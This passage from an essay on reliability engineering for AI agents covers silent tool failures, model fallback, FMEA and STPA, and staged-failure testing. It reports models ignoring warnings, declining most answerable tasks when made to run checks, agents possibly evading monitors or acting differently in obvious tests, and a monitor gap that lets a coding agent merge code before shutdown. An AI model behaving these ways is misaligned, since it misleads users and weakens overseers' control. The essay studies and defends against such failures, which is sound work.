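Retrying is a form of redundancy, so it helps only if the second attempt can succeed when the first has failed. If a database is read-only, for example, retrying a write will fail again.

Another remedy is to give the agent an alternative tool that gets the same information in a different way. *Bench2Robust* (2026) adds five such tools to a simulated shop. For example, an agent that can't look up a product by its number can search by name. The benchmark deliberately disrupts 40% of calls, a far higher rate than in a normal service. Almost half of those disruptions are silent, such as stale or incomplete results. An alternative tool helps less if it reads the same stale database as the original.

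Developers can also reproduce a failure exactly and check whether a fix works. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) replays the same planned faults for every agent. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with its real tools, then repeats it with one of 12 kinds of fault inserted. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Agents usually failed by confidently using a wrong result and seldom crashed.

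### Tools that fail silently

Dip and colleagues studied this kind of failure most closely. They sent plausible but slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them gave at least one wrong answer with a success code and no warning. One typical cause was a misspelled filter name, which the database ignored. In the worst case, the count a database returned was 691 times too large.

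They then built a catalogue of 400 records with similar faults and asked agents how many records matched two or three conditions. The faults persisted, so asking again gave the same wrong number. The harness could detect most of them with a simple identity. If A and B are two conditions:

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose the catalogue contains 120 liver samples, 30 of them from women. The two counts on the left should be 30 and 90. If the database ignores the condition on sex, it returns 120 for both, and they add up to 240 instead of 120. This mismatch proves that something is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct counts.

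What mattered most was who acted on the check. These are the percentages of wrong answers when a fault was present:

| Protection | Seven open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 89.4 | 62.3 | 59.0 |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1 | 11.3 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| It warns, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2 | 2.3 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
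| The harness withholds the failed result | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The warnings lowered the open-weight models' stated confidence, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning but gave the number anyway. When a second copy of the same model reviewed each call before it ran, 73.8% of answers were still wrong, hardly better than with no protection. When the three GPT-5.6 models had to run the check themselves, they gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly declined to answer.

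This is good evidence for putting the monitor and the fallback outside the model, as simplex designs do for vehicles, but this protection reduces availability. If a quarter of tasks involve a fault, Dip and colleagues calculate that an unprotected agent answers 90% of tasks and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong, while an agent with the strict harness answers 67% and gets 3.3% of those wrong. Under a fault, the agent with the strict harness nearly always returns a response that the answer can't be determined.

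Another version of the harness repairs the count by a different route. On six new kinds of fault, it returned more correct counts than the strict version (79 against 41) but also more wrong ones (102 against 53). It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so users would have no reason to check them.

The identity works because counting has exact rules, and nobody has a comparable equation for whether a summary of a contract is fair. Often, though, a much simpler check is enough. When agents used nine real databases with one incorrect filter name in the documentation, 89.8% of their answers were wrong. Rejecting any request whose parameters weren't on the database's published list cut this to 21.0%, about the same as the full method.

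### When many agents lose the same service

Thousands of agents may depend on the same model provider, and several providers may depend on the same network company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT, Claude and the social network X unavailable to many users.

According to Cloudflare, its engineers had changed the permissions on a database, and a query then began returning duplicate rows. These rows doubled the size of a file listing the inputs for a machine-learning model that detects automated traffic. The file exceeded a fixed size limit, and the software that read it crashed on servers around the world. Errors began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06. During the outage, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel,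 so some who wanted to route their traffic around the company had no way to do so.

A shop that used OpenAI's model and kept Anthropic's as a backup could have lost access to both that day, although neither company's models had failed. If each provider is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours, and the outages are independent, the shop is without both for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's outages come from a shared cause, as in the beta-factor model, this rises to about four and a half hours. Adding a third provider behind the same network company would barely help. Even a weaker model on the shop's own computer would help more, provided that the agent's tools don't also depend on the failed network.

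Models can also share mistakes without sharing a network. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Dip and colleagues' study, in which the agent's own model served as the reviewer, is consistent with this.

### Switching to another model

Many companies route requests automatically to a second model when the first is down, overloaded or too expensive. A provider may also do this for safety. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that redirected some Claude Fable 5 requests to a weaker model. This is a reasonable fallback for a single question, since the user still gets an answer. But when an agent is halfway through a task, the new model has to take over plans and half-finished steps that another model began.

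The GPT-5.6 results show that switching models can greatly increase an agent's rate of wrong answers, even when both models come from one company. If an outage moved an agent from Sol to Luna, and its only safeguards were warnings and permission to say "cannot be determined", its rate of wrong answers under silent faults would rise from 2.3% to 45.1%. With a harness that withholds failed results, the rate would rise from 0.0% to 1.4%. Controls outside the model seem to remain effective after a switch much better than instructions to the model do.

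Pan and colleagues' rule is that evidence belongs to an exact configuration. If someone changes the model, prompt, tools or workflow, engineers should record the change and retest whatever it affects. After a change of model, that would include at least:

- whether the new model fills in tool requests correctly, including names, units and dates;
- whether it reports obstacles and acts on warnings;
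- whether it stays within its permissions when a task is impossible;
- whether it can take over a task at any step without repeating a payment or assuming that an unfinished step succeeded;
- whether the monitors still work, since engineers set their thresholds using the old model's behaviour.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use the term "model swap discontinuity" for the gap that a model upgrade suddenly creates between an agent and its safeguards. Permissions and review habits tend to slacken more gradually, over months.

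An outage leaves no time for retesting, so a company has to test its fallback model beforehand, with the same tools and prompts. It could also give the fallback fewer permissions, such as reading orders but not changing them. Someone also has to be in charge of switching models. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety documents of leading AI developers include the power to pause a model or fall back to a weaker, trusted one, but don't name a person or team who holds that power.

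### FMEA for an agent

Pan and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis to AI. Besides broken parts, their list of failures includes poisoned memory, unsafe actions, and facts that get lost as agents summarise them for one another. The row on failed tools lists timeouts and changed interfaces as causes, and a rise in tool errors or unusually long runs as warning signs. The remedies include health monitoring and *circuit breakers*, which temporarily stop calls to a failing tool.

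This works well for the read-only database. Errors accumulate, the circuit breaker opens, and the agent stops sending repeated requests to a server that technicians are trying to copy. But a search that ignores a filter produces neither errors nor long runs, so a team that copied the row would miss the failures that misled nearly every agent in Dip and colleagues' tests. The team would need a separate row for silent failures, with its own detection method.

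Pan and colleagues also count an agent's decision to stop and ask for help as reliable behaviour, even though the task is unfinished and most benchmarks would record a failure. They recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program, and putting every action through a separate check that the agent can't switch off. These are sensible proposals, but their worked cases concern driverless cars and perception models, not agents.

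### STPA for a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues did not use FMEA because it focuses on how individual parts fail, and they were more interested in how working parts interact. They applied STPA, among other methods, to an imaginary AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They chose this setting because mistakes there could weaken the safeguards meant to catch them.

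One of their eight hazards is that someone gives the agent a problem that "exceeds its validated operational profile". This is the nearest thing an agent has to leaving an operational design domain (ODD), and the requirements that follow from it look familiar:

1. The company must define the boundaries of the profile and enforce them.
2. If a task goes outside them, the system must detect this and either halt or continue in a degraded mode under closer supervision.
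3. If the agent has already finished such a task and caused losses, the company must quarantine the results and check or redo the work independently.

The third requirement has no equivalent for a shuttle, because a collision can't be quarantined or undone. Engineers have this option with agents because much of an agent's work can be reversed for a time, though a sent payment or a deleted backup may not be.

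Other findings concern timing. The study assumes that an automated monitor reviews the agent's work after a session ends and that a person sees a suspicious case about 30 minutes later. An agent can merge a lot of code in that time, so shutting it down would be the right action but too late. Every component would have worked as designed, so FMEA might well miss this problem.

The study relies on public documents, and the analysts don't claim that any real company has these hazards. They also don't rank the hazards, because that would require incident records that only the developers have.

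### Whether open-ended use defeats the methods

One argument that these methods transfer is that they have needed few changes. Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA in its standard form, and Rismani and colleagues had earlier concluded that its steps work for AI with a few adaptations, including for a generative model. Pan and colleagues consider the established principles a usable foundation but also want new measurements and safeguards for systems that keep changing themselves.

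One objection to using these methods for general-purpose models is that nobody can say where such a model's validated profile ends. A team can validate a shuttle on one route, but nobody has a list of what people ask a general-purpose model to do. Detecting that a task lies outside the profile is also at least as hard as detecting an unfamiliar image. The analysis also grows quickly. Carlucci and colleagues' deliberately simple diagram had seven control actions, which led to about 250 loss scenarios. They needed one language model to generate the scenarios and another to condense them into around 30 types.

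Sceptics can add that safety engineers usually assume faults, such as a broken sensor, don't adapt, but an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle might look for a way past its monitor. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that one of their methods would not cover an agent that deliberately evaded its controls.

I find the objection much stronger against models than against particular agents.

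The shop's agent may receive any request, but it can act only through the tools and permissions the shop gives it. Engineers can therefore limit its actions instead of the topics it handles. Ordinary software can check whether an agent may refund more than £50, but no software can reliably check whether a complaint resembles the ones in the tests. The robot arm that grips only listed workpieces is limited in the same way. This approach doesn't help much with a coding agent that has a command line, since it can do nearly anything through that one tool.

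The evidence so far is against the objection that better models will make these methods unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues found that over two years, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a good deal. In Dip and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate of the three GPT-5.6 models on fault-free tasks but, without protection, the most often wrong on faulty ones. It was also by far the best at acting on a warning, so more capable models may need different safeguards rather than none.

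### Tests that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiments would test the safeguards on failures their designers didn't have in mind. Dip and colleagues partly did this by writing six new kinds of fault after freezing their method. On these faults, in tests that ran the harness without a model, their check cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. On the six kinds it was built to catch, it cut them from 74.0% to 1.7%. The check was therefore much less effective on the new faults, though it still removed more than half of the errors. If independent teams wrote the new faults and the reduction held up across many kinds of task, that would support the engineers who think the methods transfer. The sceptics would be right if the reduction shrank towards zero as the tasks became more varied.

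An agent should not be able to tell that a failure is staged, because an agent that reports every missing file in an obvious test may not do so during real work. Companies could insert harmless failures into real tasks, such as making a file unavailable for an hour, and check whether the agent reports them.

Staging failures is also much faster than waiting for real ones. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that an agent leaves out fewer than 1 obstacle in 1,000 takes about 3,000 obstacles without an omission. If a tool fails in 1% of ordinary tasks, encountering that many obstacles takes about 300,000 tasks, and the tests must be repeated when the model changes. Staging a failure in every task reduces the number to about 3,000. Each task needs several runs, because Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

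Records from real use would need a denominator, such as the number of tool calls or hours worked. Pan and colleagues illustrate why, using older data on how often driverless test cars dropped out of automated mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month between late 2017 and late 2019, but once they allowed for how irregularly the events were spread, they couldn't distinguish the fall from no change. For agents, the public record consists mostly of individual incidents, with no measure of total use comparable to miles driven.
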